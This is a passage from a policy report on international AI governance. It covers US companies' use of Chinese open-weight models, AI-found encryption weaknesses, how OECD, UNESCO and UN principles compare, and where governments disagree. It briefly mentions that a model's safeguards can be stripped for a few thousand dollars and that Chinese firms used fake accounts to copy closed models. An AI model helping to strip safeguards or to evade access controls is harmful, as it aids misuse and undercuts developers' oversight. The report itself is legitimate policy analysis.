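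The committees found widespread use of Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb uses them for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash, a food delivery company, has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one would take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer. Companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and the committees concede that no American open-weight model matches them on price and performance.

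The chairmen compare US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models with the use of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually set up a $5 billion programme to replace. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they warn removing the models later would also take years and cost taxpayers billions. The chairmen's report recommends keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

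The Huawei comparison is only partly convincing. Airbnb runs its copies on servers in the United States, and the committees agree that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. A Chinese developer also can't switch those copies off. It can change the licence for future versions, and the committees say some developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, but DoorDash would still have the version it already uses.

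In some ways, though, models are harder to deal with than equipment. A telephone company can count its Huawei radios, but someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. The committees also warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. That would be true of any model whose developer kept its training data secret, including an American one.

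The committees' strongest evidence is about hacking. An American developer reported in September 2026 that an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees say anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The developer who made the comparison competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency, NIST, also called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far.

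The chairmen propose a national effort to build American models that companies can download and adapt. This would reduce dependence on China and give American companies a supplier they trust more. It would not address hacking, because criminals could download the American models too. The chairmen therefore object mainly to who makes the open models, rather than to open release.

Their report also shows that keeping weights secret gives a developer only limited control, because others can use paid access to copy a model's abilities without stealing the weights. According to the committees, Chinese companies used fake accounts and proxy networks to collect large numbers of answers from closed American models, then trained their own models to imitate them.

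*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese commentators on the committees' August request for documents. They called the request politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They have a point about costs, given why companies chose the models, but political motives wouldn't make the evidence on hacking wrong.

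### Unpublished weaknesses in encryption

Developers sometimes have to decide whether to share a discovery that an AI system has made. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption designed to resist quantum computers, by an internal model. One paper describes a new attack, but a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the American standards.

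Other findings remained secret. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that unpublished discoveries affected encryption already in use. US officials urged organisations to switch to newer methods faster, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government about the weaknesses they found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The New York Times had reported that the US National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, but they did not announce a pause in the statement.

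The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that no one can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Her position fits most of what the two companies did, but not the pause that the agency reportedly wanted.

Goldwasser's argument is persuasive, especially given how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. If the four-to-seven-month gap in hacking also holds for cryptography, secrecy might protect the findings for only about half a year, and replacing the encryption in banks, phones and government systems usually takes much longer. Restricting the details still makes sense in the meantime, because officials can tell people to switch encryption without explaining how to carry out the attack.

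### What the principles would decide

| Question | OECD recommendation | UNESCO recommendation | Resolution 78/265 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should Moonshot have published the weights? | Only with safeguards against misuse (1.2b) and no "unreasonable" risk (1.4a) | On a strict reading, not until measures preclude harm (25); wider access counts in favour (28) | Test first (6b); study and balance the benefits and risks (6o) |
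| May the United States keep Chinese models out of federal work? | Yes, though it should encourage competition (2.3b) | Probably, though it should encourage cooperation across "geo-technological lines" (83) | Yes, national approaches may differ (6) |
| Should the companies publish the weaknesses? | Share knowledge "as appropriate" (2.5b) | No direct rule | Share information "on mutually agreed terms" (6n) |

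The OECD's principles would have required Moonshot to do something about misuse, and it did. They don't specify whether a model that still solves 81% of the hacking tasks poses an unreasonable risk. The clause on overriding and decommissioning systems is also hard to apply, because Moonshot can't repair or retire a copy on someone else's computer. Whoever runs the copy can switch it off, but that person may be a criminal. A strict reader could conclude that no dangerous model should have open weights, while a lenient one could point to the words "as appropriate".

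UNESCO's paragraph 25, on precluding harm, gives the clearest reason for holding the weights back. Taken literally, it would prevent nearly every open release, which is hard to reconcile with UNESCO's support for wide access and local adaptation. The Montréal Declaration would restrict public access when misuse is both likely and dangerous, a more direct test than anything in the three texts. That test would probably have counted against openly releasing K3.1 Pro, unless Moonshot could show that DeepSeek's model had already caused the harm.

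The three texts offer more guidance on how to use Chinese models than on whether to use them. Under OECD principle 1.5, AI actors should keep datasets and decisions traceable and cooperate with suppliers of AI knowledge. This supports the committees' recommendation that companies should know which models they are running. The principle would apply equally to American models, and none of the texts gives a government reason to suspect a model merely because of its country of origin.

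The texts offer the least help with the encryption findings, because they mostly cover access to AI systems rather than dangerous discoveries that AI systems make. UNESCO allows transparency to give way to security, but its transparency clauses concern how a system works. The General Assembly encourages people to report faults in AI systems, but the encryption faults are in other software. A bank in Nairobi may rely on the same encryption as one in New York, and UNESCO's principle of solidarity suggests that someone should warn both. No clause specifies who should do it, or how soon after telling the US government.

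## Where do governments disagree about the principles?

Governments disagree about whether human rights or economic development should come first, who should make decisions about AI, and whether the principles apply to armies. They seldom reject a principle such as safety or transparency outright. The best evidence comes from the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where governments gave prepared statements on the same topics.

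The Dialogue does not write rules. Its main result was an 18-page summary by the two Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They released it on 8 September, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027.

Sources differ on how many people attended. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. FES's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives around 4,000 from more than 170 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000, including delegations from 163 countries. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend, and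 a country can have participants without sending a delegation. The figure of 163 matters most because at least 30 of the 193 UN members apparently sent no delegation, although some accounts say all of them took part.

### The American and Chinese resolutions

In 2024 the United States and China each led a General Assembly resolution on AI. China's resolution, 78/311, is about "capacity-building", which means helping countries gain the skills, infrastructure and institutions to use and govern AI. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 July 2024, again without a vote.

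| Subject | Resolution 78/265 (US-led) | Resolution 78/311 (China-led) |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and close gaps in access | Help developing countries build AI capabilities |
| Human rights | Stop using systems that cannot comply with human-rights law (5) | AI should respect human rights; no call to stop using anything |
| Safety | Seventeen items, including testing before use (6) | No comparable list |
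| Developing countries | One of several subjects (4) | The main subject |
| Armed forces | Excluded | Excluded |

A government could carry out both resolutions. Each sponsor devoted most of its resolution to its own priority and some of it to the other sponsor's.

The most pointed clause in resolution 78/311 calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. A Chinese diplomat could reasonably call US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China discriminatory. The United States supported the resolution anyway, presumably because it doesn't think the clause covers national security measures.

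### Are human rights the foundation?

An EJIL: Talk! post concludes that the need for a rights-based approach "divides jurisdictions". The European Union's statement in Geneva, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), describes the EU's approach as "grounded in international human rights law". EJIL: Talk! found similar language in the statements of Australia and Uruguay, but no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries. The statements of Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either.

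The finding about the bloc is correct, since the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) contains none of those three words. It does call transparency, accountability, human oversight, safeguards against discrimination and "respect for international law" essential. The drafters chose not to name human rights, though a lawyer could still find them in the statement, because international law includes the human-rights treaties that most of these countries have ratified.

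That omission is weaker evidence of a division than it looks, because a joint statement contains only what the whole bloc will accept. Uruguay, which read out the G77 statement, refers to human-rights law in its own. The United Arab Emirates also supported the G77's position in June, then added the rights of women, children and people with disabilities to its own priorities (UAE Mission to the UN, 2026). Japan and Türkiye, both OECD members, accepted principle 1.2, on human rights and democratic values, years ago. In May 2026 the G77 said that countries should base their analysis of AI's risks on UNESCO's principles, which rest on human rights, and complained about the misuse of AI for surveillance.

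American officials have also changed their language. The US-led resolution of March 2024 has the strongest human-rights clause of any General Assembly text on AI. Two years later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set out American policy in New Delhi without mentioning human rights. He spoke instead of preventing censorship, protecting children and avoiding "tyrannical control" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Some of these are human-rights concerns under other names, but he cited no treaty that others could hold the government to.

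China's main text on the subject is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. It asks developers to respect "the rights and interests of humanity". The phrase resembles "human rights", which a person can claim against a government, but it also covers the interests of humanity, which a government can claim to be serving.

The choice of foundation matters when a useful system harms someone's rights. For example, a ministry might want to use face recognition to pay welfare benefits, which would reach remote villages quickly but let the police track everyone who collects a payment. If human rights are the foundation, the ministry has to prevent the tracking or show that it is necessary and proportionate, whereas if development is the foundation, the ministry could argue that the benefits to the villages outweigh the loss of privacy. The G77 statement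 gives no rule for such a case, though its demand for safeguards would count against the tracking.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists human rights, especially the protection of children, as the third of four areas where the Co-Chairs saw "emerging convergence". But the Co-Chairs say only that governments must "consider" these rights throughout an AI system's life cycle, which lets a government consider a right and then override it. The European Union had wanted much more, and its *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* asked for a mechanism to track whether governments kept their human-rights commitments at home.

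Some developing countries also want firmer language. Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI* reports that a coalition of 41 countries from around the world called for AI governance "firmly anchored" in human-rights law. So the disagreement is not simply between rich and poor countries, although the EU is the most insistent and the G77, as a bloc, the most reticent.

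### Do access and development come first?

The G77 describes AI as "first and foremost, a development issue". The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, uses almost the same words in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Both fear that poorer countries will depend permanently on foreign systems, some of them trained on those countries' own data. American models accounted for about 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025, and Chinese models for about 6%, according to a RAND analysis that Third World Network cites.

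The G77 asked for lasting support for universities, regulators and research centres, not just short training courses, and for voluntary funds to pay for it. In May, it also called for technology transfer "on fair and equitable terms", whereas the wording in resolution 78/265 is "mutually agreed terms". The G77's wording would make it easier to criticise a company that refused to transfer its technology or asked a price that no poor country could pay.

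In April, the G77 asked the Dialogue to discuss how "unilateral coercive measures", a standard UN term for sanctions, affect developing countries' access to AI. China opposed such measures in its 2023 initiative. The EU and the United States use sanctions, so general agreement on capacity-building wouldn't do much to settle this issue.

The UN's own consultation seems to support the bloc's priorities. In Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, researchers at the Brookings Institution and other think tanks report that it drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. (The notes of one participant, Richardson (2026), in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue*, give "more than 150" submissions, perhaps because of a missing zero.)

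The ranking may not show which themes governments care about most. The questionnaire, part of which appears in the organisation's own reply, OECD (2026), asked respondents to choose up to four themes from a list that included both safety and capacity-building. If the ranking comes from those answers, it reflects only how many respondents chose each theme. Suppose 100 governments replied, and 85 chose capacity-building and 80 chose safety. Capacity-building would rank first, but at least 65 governments would have chosen both.

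The split also doesn't closely follow the line between rich and poor countries. More than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Many of the groups that put safety first were therefore probably from developing countries, whose governments put capacity-building first. Each group prioritised what it lacked. For example, a ministry without a computing centre wants one, while a campaign group in the same city may worry more about how the ministry will use it.

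The United States also wants poorer countries to use more AI, but by buying American systems. Kratsios offered loans, a new World Bank fund and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers to help countries adopt them, and dismissed "equity" as one of several "risk-focused obsessions". He said adoption depends on public trust, and the EU said much the same in Geneva. A health ministry that needs a working system next year may well do better from the American offer than from a UN fund that doesn't exist yet. But the offer does less for a country that wants to build its own models, and a later American government could withdraw it.

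All three sides appeal to sovereignty but mean different things by it. For Kratsios, "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best technology available, which he said was American. China's ambassador in Geneva said that digital sovereignty is the right to choose AI products without being "coerced into taking sides", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). This suits China, whose companies offer the main alternative to American products. The G77 means "policy space", or a government's freedom to set its own rules. A country that ran its hospitals on a single American system could be sovereign in Kratsios's sense but have very little policy space if the supplier changed its terms.

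### Who should decide?

The United States opposes UN involvement most bluntly. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He criticised the UN Dialogue for its "atmosphere of fear" and said that AI governance "must be local". He argued that rules based on speculative risks protect the biggest companies from competition and shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

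The point about competition is reasonable, since a large company can afford more lawyers and testers than a start-up. But it is an argument against burdensome rules, which the Dialogue has no power to make. The real American worry is where such talks could lead. In September, Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That worry has some basis. Two months later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

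The United States does accept some cooperation. A State Department official saw value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), and American policy favours work among like-minded countries. Pax Silica, the American initiative to secure the supply of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by late June 2026. The American withdrawal from UNESCO, due at the end of December, is consistent with this preference, although the stated reasons were UNESCO's social agenda and its admission of Palestine, not AI. After withdrawing, the United States will have no vote if UNESCO revises its recommendation.

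China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. China gives up little by this, because it has many allies there, and the position appeals to countries that the G7 and the OECD leave out. But China is also building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to set it up in Shanghai in July 2026, less than two weeks after the UN Dialogue, according to Tanner and colleagues.

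The G77 calls the UN "the most legitimate and inclusive forum", but it also insists on national sovereignty and policy space. It told the consultation in May that voluntary approaches alone were "insufficient to address systemic risks". These demands are hard to combine, because a binding UN rule would reduce the freedom of the countries that accepted it. Most likely, the bloc wants binding duties mainly for the companies and countries that build the most powerful systems.

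Russia's view is fairly close to the American one. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council that states should decide on human control of AI at the national level, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. He added that any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus, which would give every participant a veto. At the same meeting, the French foreign minister urged countries to write common rules within the UN.

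Governments also disagree about who else should take part. The EU calls the participation of companies, researchers and civil society "essential". According to Richardson, the American representative in Geneva wanted industry as a "full partner", arguing that companies often understand AI development better than governments do. The G77 accepts that others should contribute but wants to preserve the "intergovernmental nature" of the process. Its caution is understandable, because most large AI companies are American or Chinese, and giving them seats could strengthen the two countries that already have the most influence. But excluding outsiders would also keep out the campaigners who criticise the G77's own governments.

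Countries are taking part in more than one forum at once. El Salvador co-chaired the UN Dialogue days after joining Pax Silica. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama, all G77 members, joined Pax Silica at the same time, as did the EU.

### Does any of this apply to armies?

Resolution 78/265 covers only AI systems "in the non-military domain", and resolution 78/311 has the same limit. The Assembly applied this limit again in 2025 when it created the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue. UNESCO's recommendation has no such exclusion, but it covers AI only within UNESCO's mandate, which is education, science, culture and communication. Its rule that people should not cede life-and-death decisions to machines would apply well to a battlefield, but a defence ministry could argue that military matters fall outside that mandate.

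None of the resolutions defines "non-military". They clearly cover police forces, so the request to stop using systems that violate human rights applies to face recognition on city streets. It is less clear whether they cover an intelligence agency that serves both the army and the police, or a model that measures crops from satellite images and also identifies tanks. The natural reading is that the principles cover measuring crops but not identifying tanks, even though the developer, the model and its faults are the same.

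At the Security Council in November, Guterres warned that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring and that this raised questions about accountability. In the United States, for example, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders officials to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues. A company that wrote UNESCO's limits into its terms of use could therefore lose its military customers. If a company dropped those limits to keep its government contracts, some civilian customers may notice.

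The General Assembly deals with military AI in separate resolutions. In December 2024 it voted 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against, to affirm that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. Earlier that month it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The United States voted against the following year's resolution on these weapons. Guterres wants a binding treaty on them, but governments have not started negotiating one.

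The Assembly had to vote on the military AI texts, while both civilian resolutions passed without a vote. Excluding military uses probably made that possible. The most widely supported UN texts on AI therefore don't cover the uses where a mistake is most likely to kill someone.

China's 2023 initiative urges all countries, and large powers in particular, to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI, but the resolution China sponsored the following year leaves the subject out. Although the Dialogue in Geneva was non-military, Guterres used its opening to call again for controls on autonomous weapons. Civil-society groups asked the Co-Chairs to include a ban on AI that applies lethal force, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of the four areas of convergence mentions weapons.

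### Who was absent when the texts were written?

Some of these disputes stem from which governments took part in the negotiations. China, India and Russia had no vote on the OECD recommendation, and the United States was not a member of UNESCO when the UNESCO recommendation was negotiated. In 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118, mostly developing countries, were party to none.

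The principles reflect which countries negotiated them. The OECD left out technology transfer, while UNESCO, where developing countries were a majority, included a duty of solidarity. But absence from the OECD negotiations doesn't fully explain the differences, because China and India accepted much the same principles as the OECD's through the G20.

A seat at the UN does not guarantee much influence either. In April, the G77 asked the Co-Chairs to avoid overlapping sessions, because a delegation of two or three people can't attend them all. It also asked for travel support and asked whether there would be interpreters. According to Richardson, African participants in Geneva complained that frequent visa refusals kept their experts out of international meetings, and some proposed an "AI passport". A government whose only AI specialist can't get a visa may be officially counted as taking part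 but have nobody to negotiate the text.

The UN made some effort to correct this. The Global Network Initiative sees the choice of El Salvador and Estonia to co-chair as a move away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums. The Co-Chairs also consulted for about six months before the meeting, partly online. That is better than inviting comments on a finished draft, but nobody has shown which submissions, if any, changed anything.

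### How deep is the division?

The General Assembly adopted both 2024 resolutions without a vote, which is the strongest evidence against a deep division. China co-sponsored the American resolution, and the United States supported the Chinese one. Governments with fundamentally incompatible views of AI would probably not have done this twice in four months.

But agreeing required little of governments. Neither resolution is binding, commits anyone to a sum of money, or covers military uses of AI. A government that disliked a clause could accept it and ignore it later. The resolutions show that governments could agree on a shared vocabulary, but they don't show that governments had settled who would pay or who would make decisions.

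The consensus broke down over a specific decision, the appointment of the Scientific Panel's 40 members. The Assembly had created the panel without a vote in August 2025, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the appointments. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The result suggests that the United States was isolated, rather than that governments had split into two camps, although about 70 members did not vote.

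American policy has changed more than the principles have. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security* (December 2024), Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, thanked the United States for its "international leadership" on AI governance. Fourteen months later, under a new American president, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI altogether. A later president could reverse this. Europe's insistence on human rights and the G77's on development have lasted longer and will probably outlast several American administrations.

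Even the United States and China have found something to agree on. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls their September 2026 talks the first AI dialogue between the two countries, though their officials had also met on the subject in 2024. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between them on AI incidents. Such a deal doesn't require them to share a view of human rights or the UN, only to want to avoid misunderstandings by talking to each other.

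Governments may be able to agree next on protecting children. The EU, the Co-Chairs, Guterres and Kratsios all named it as a priority in 2026, and the G7 leaders made commitments on it in June, including safety by design and age-appropriate chatbots. A government can support those measures whether it starts from human rights or from development. But the United States would raise the same objection as before if a UN inspector were to check a company's chatbot.

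## Do shared principles lead to shared rules and conduct?

Governments that endorse the same AI principles have borrowed some of the same terms for their laws, but those laws mostly impose different duties. It is harder to tell whether the principles change what governments and companies do, since most of the evidence is self-reported.

### One set of principles, 74 requirements

The most detailed comparison of national AI rules comes from Digital Policy Alert, a Swiss-based project that tracks digital regulation. Its researchers went paragraph by paragraph through eleven sets of rules from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States. They labelled each provision with the requirement it contained, then assigned each requirement to one of the OECD's five principles.

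*Governments use different policy areas for each OECD AI Principle* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) reports 74 different requirements, used 744 times in total across seven jurisdictions. Only three appeared in all seven: data protection, non-discrimination, and disclosure of technical documentation about an AI system. More than a third appeared in just one or two.

The 744 figure is a poor measure of agreement because it must include repeated uses within a jurisdiction. If each jurisdiction counted once per requirement, the total could not exceed 74 × 7 = 518. The finding of only three common requirements is more informative, but the test is harsh, because a requirement fails if a single government leaves it out. For example, telling people when they are dealing with AI doesn't count as common, even though five of the seven jurisdictions wanted it.

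Governments also gave the principles different amounts of space. *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) reports that the EU devoted over 40% of its requirements to accountability and China devoted over 30% to fairness, while safety took up about 20% everywhere. These shares measure how much of the text concerns each principle, so one strict safety rule would count for less than five weak ones.

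Another limit of the study is that only four of its eleven texts, the EU's AI Act and three Chinese regulations, were binding law. The Argentine, Brazilian, Canadian and South Korean texts were still bills in mid-2024, and the three American documents did not directly bind companies. One of those three, President Biden's executive order, has since been revoked.

The researchers themselves matched the rules to the OECD's principles, so a match also doesn't show that lawmakers had the principles in mind. China accepted similar principles through the G20 but never adhered to the OECD recommendation, and its rules still contain all three common requirements. Governments facing the same problems might have written those rules without the principles.

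### What happened to transparency

*Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On* (Giardini, Fischer and Fritz, 2024) examines how the same eleven texts treat principle 1.3, on transparency and explainability. The table shows three of the duties it identifies.

| Jurisdiction | Tell people that AI is in use | Label AI-generated content | Explain a system to people who ask |
|---|---|---|---|
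| Brazil (bill) | Systems that interact with people | None | All systems, with a detailed list of what to explain |
| China (in force) | Recommendation algorithms | Labels that don't obstruct the content | None |
| EU (adopted) | High-risk systems and any that interact with people | Machine-readable marks, plus disclosure of deepfakes | People affected by high-risk systems |
| South Korea (bill) | High-risk systems | None | People affected by high-risk systems, with a set procedure |
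| United States (not binding on companies) | Government agencies; voluntary for others | Officials to draft guidance | All automated systems, voluntary |

Argentina's bill had only the last of these duties and Canada's had none of them, although both required some public technical information.

Suppose a company runs a shopping app with a chatbot and a feed of recommended products. Under these rules, it would have to tell Brazilian users that the chatbot was AI, and European users too, unless this was obvious. In China, the duty to disclose would apply to the feed. In South Korea, it would apply to neither the chatbot nor the feed, unless the system counted as high-risk. All these governments could fairly say they were following principle 1.3, because it leaves the details to "the context".

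The specific rules differ even for the three common requirements. Fritz and Giardini compare China and the EU on non-discrimination. China requires providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory content and prohibits providers of recommendation algorithms from charging customers discriminatory prices. The EU bans social scoring and requires developers of high-risk systems to guard against bias in their training data. A company could therefore meet all of China's non-discrimination requirements while meeting few of the EU's.

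Fritz and Giardini argue that differing rules hurt small companies most and may lead some to avoid whole markets. In their example, a company that has had a serious AI incident might have to send several notices, with different contents and deadlines, while still trying to repair the damage. But some differences are deliberate. A government worried about deepfakes, for example, has good reason to regulate them before its neighbours do.

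For this reason they recommend interoperability of governance (making different rules compatible) rather than a single world rulebook. For instance, Singapore and the United States have published a "crosswalk" that matches the parts of Singapore's AI testing framework to the parts of an American one. A company that has done the work for one can see how much of the other it has already covered.

### What national strategies have in common

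Many more governments have written AI strategies than AI laws. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, searched for strategies from 205 countries and found that 95 had published one. They excluded documents that were unavailable or not in English and counted updated versions separately, for a total of 74 national and three regional strategies.

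They built their codebook of goals, approaches and principles from the strategies themselves and copied out the supporting passage for every label, so another researcher could check their decisions.

| What the strategy contains | Type | Strategies out of 74 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 | 82% |
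| Becoming a leader in AI | Goal | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security | Goal | 15 | 20% |

Human dignity appeared in fewer than 35 strategies, and so did diversity and inclusion. Fewer than 30 proposed public consultation or focused on legislation and regulation. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that governments have converged on ethical language more than on the commitments that would give it substance, and warn of "ethics washing", or using ethical language without acting on it.

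The gap between 68 and 23 probably overstates the problem. "Ethical use" is a broad category that includes privacy, transparency and trust, while the 23 are only the strategies that made human rights a goal. A government that protected privacy, which is a human right, could be counted in the 68 but not in the 23. The low number for legislation matters more, because a strategy that promises ethical AI but plans no rules leaves companies to decide what "ethical" means.

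The study is also better evidence of what strategies contain now than of how they changed. Convergence means becoming more alike over time, but the researchers mostly counted how often each item appeared in each year. They had 18 strategies from 2019 and only three from 2017, so nearly every count rose between those years. They acknowledge this and explain that percentages would have been misleading with so few documents.

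The comparison with regional strategies has a similar difficulty. African countries' strategies matched the African Union's most closely, and the researchers suggest that governments with little AI expertise used it as a template. EU members' strategies matched the European Commission's on economic aims and regulation but covered diversity and inclusion less. But the EU strategy in this comparison dates from 2025, so most of the national ones came first and cannot have copied it.

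The OECD reached a more positive conclusion in its 2024 report to ministers. It found that 41 Adherents had a national strategy and that most strategies shared the aims of the OECD's principles. Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told it that they had drawn on the principles directly, which is decent evidence that the principles influenced those four strategies. But neither study compares Adherents with similar non-adhering countries, so the studies don't show how different the other strategies would have been without the principles.

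### The definition that governments did copy

The OECD's definition of an AI system spread much more successfully than its principles did. The EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words. Its main change is to move the OECD's closing sentence, about how systems vary in autonomy and in how far they adapt after deployment, into the definition itself. The Council of Europe's convention keeps both sentences almost intact, but changes "can" to "may" in the phrase about systems influencing their surroundings.

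Lawmakers had good reasons to copy the definition. A law on AI needs one, writing one is hard, and using an existing one commits a government to nothing. Companies also benefit from a shared definition, because their lawyers have to decide only once whether a product is AI. By contrast, a government that copied another's rules on hiring software would impose costs on its own employers.

Timing also helped, because the OECD revised its definition while the EU was still negotiating its law. The EU takes part in the OECD's work, so each may well have influenced the other.

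Companies can learn from a shared definition which systems a law might cover, but not what they have to do. A program that ranks job applicants is an AI system under both the AI Act and the convention. The AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use and places detailed duties on the developer and the employer. The convention, once in force, will oblige each country to protect applicants' rights but let it choose how.

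### How the organisations follow up

The OECD, UNESCO and the G7 each have a way of checking what happened after they published their principles, but all three rely heavily on information from the governments or companies concerned.

The OECD asks national officials twice a year to list their AI policies. By January 2024 its database held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, of which Adherents and the EU had reported 850. The database is useful for finding out what other countries are trying, but a strategy, a grant and a law can each count as an initiative, and the total doesn't show whether any of them worked. According to the OECD's report to its Council, few governments had set up ways to evaluate their strategies.

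The OECD also sent governments a questionnaire in December 2023, when the principles had 46 Adherents. Seventeen governments answered the question about the opportunities of advanced AI, and only seven answered the one about risks. Most respondents said the principles had helped them. Those that reported difficulties said the main one was turning such broad principles into practical measures. The next report is due by May 2029.

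**UNESCO's readiness assessments.** UNESCO's director-general promised in 2021 that the organization would ask all 193 members to report regularly on their progress, according to Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. UNESCO's main tool, however, is the readiness assessment, which it launched in December 2022 after members asked for help working out where they stood. Its *Readiness assessment methodology* covers five areas: law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology.

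The AI readiness assessments find gaps. OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) reports that Cambodia was working on laws covering data protection and cybersecurity but had no finished national AI strategy. India's assessment involved more than 600 people over eighteen months, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

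India's technology ministry released that assessment jointly with UNESCO. Such cooperation gives researchers access to officials and data and makes the government more likely to act on the results, but it also makes a damning report less likely. Readiness also doesn't guarantee compliance, since a country could have excellent laboratories, trained regulators and a data protection law and still use AI for mass surveillance.

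Since February 2025, organisations have been able to publish reports through the OECD on how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The OECD received 25 reports in the first year. In May 2026, it launched a simpler version of the questionnaire, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use them (OECD, 2026). More than 50 organisations promised to complete it.

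By 19 November 2026 the OECD's list showed 35 reports dated that year. Only about 20 of the organisations named in the May announcement had filed one. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not, although the OECD accepts reports at any time. At least 15 of the 25 reports from 2025 came from organisations that filed again in 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

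The total is a poor measure of how much of the most advanced AI the reports cover. The list includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school, but no Chinese company, even though Chinese companies make the best open-weight models.

The bigger problem is that the OECD says it does not review or verify the reports before publication, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. When the OECD analysed the first reports in September 2025, it found leading developers taking "significant steps" to make their systems more secure, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Companies chose whether to report and what to include, so this finding is evidence of what they were willing to say in public.

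These reports still have some value. If a company writes that outsiders test every model before release, a journalist can ask who tested the latest one. Annual reports also make it easier to notice when a company drops a promise. Reports are most useful for this when the promises are specific, but the format doesn't always produce specific promises. Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, notes that organisations describe their practices in narrative form, and sees this flexibility as both a strength and a limitation.

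### Why principles may work better in medicine

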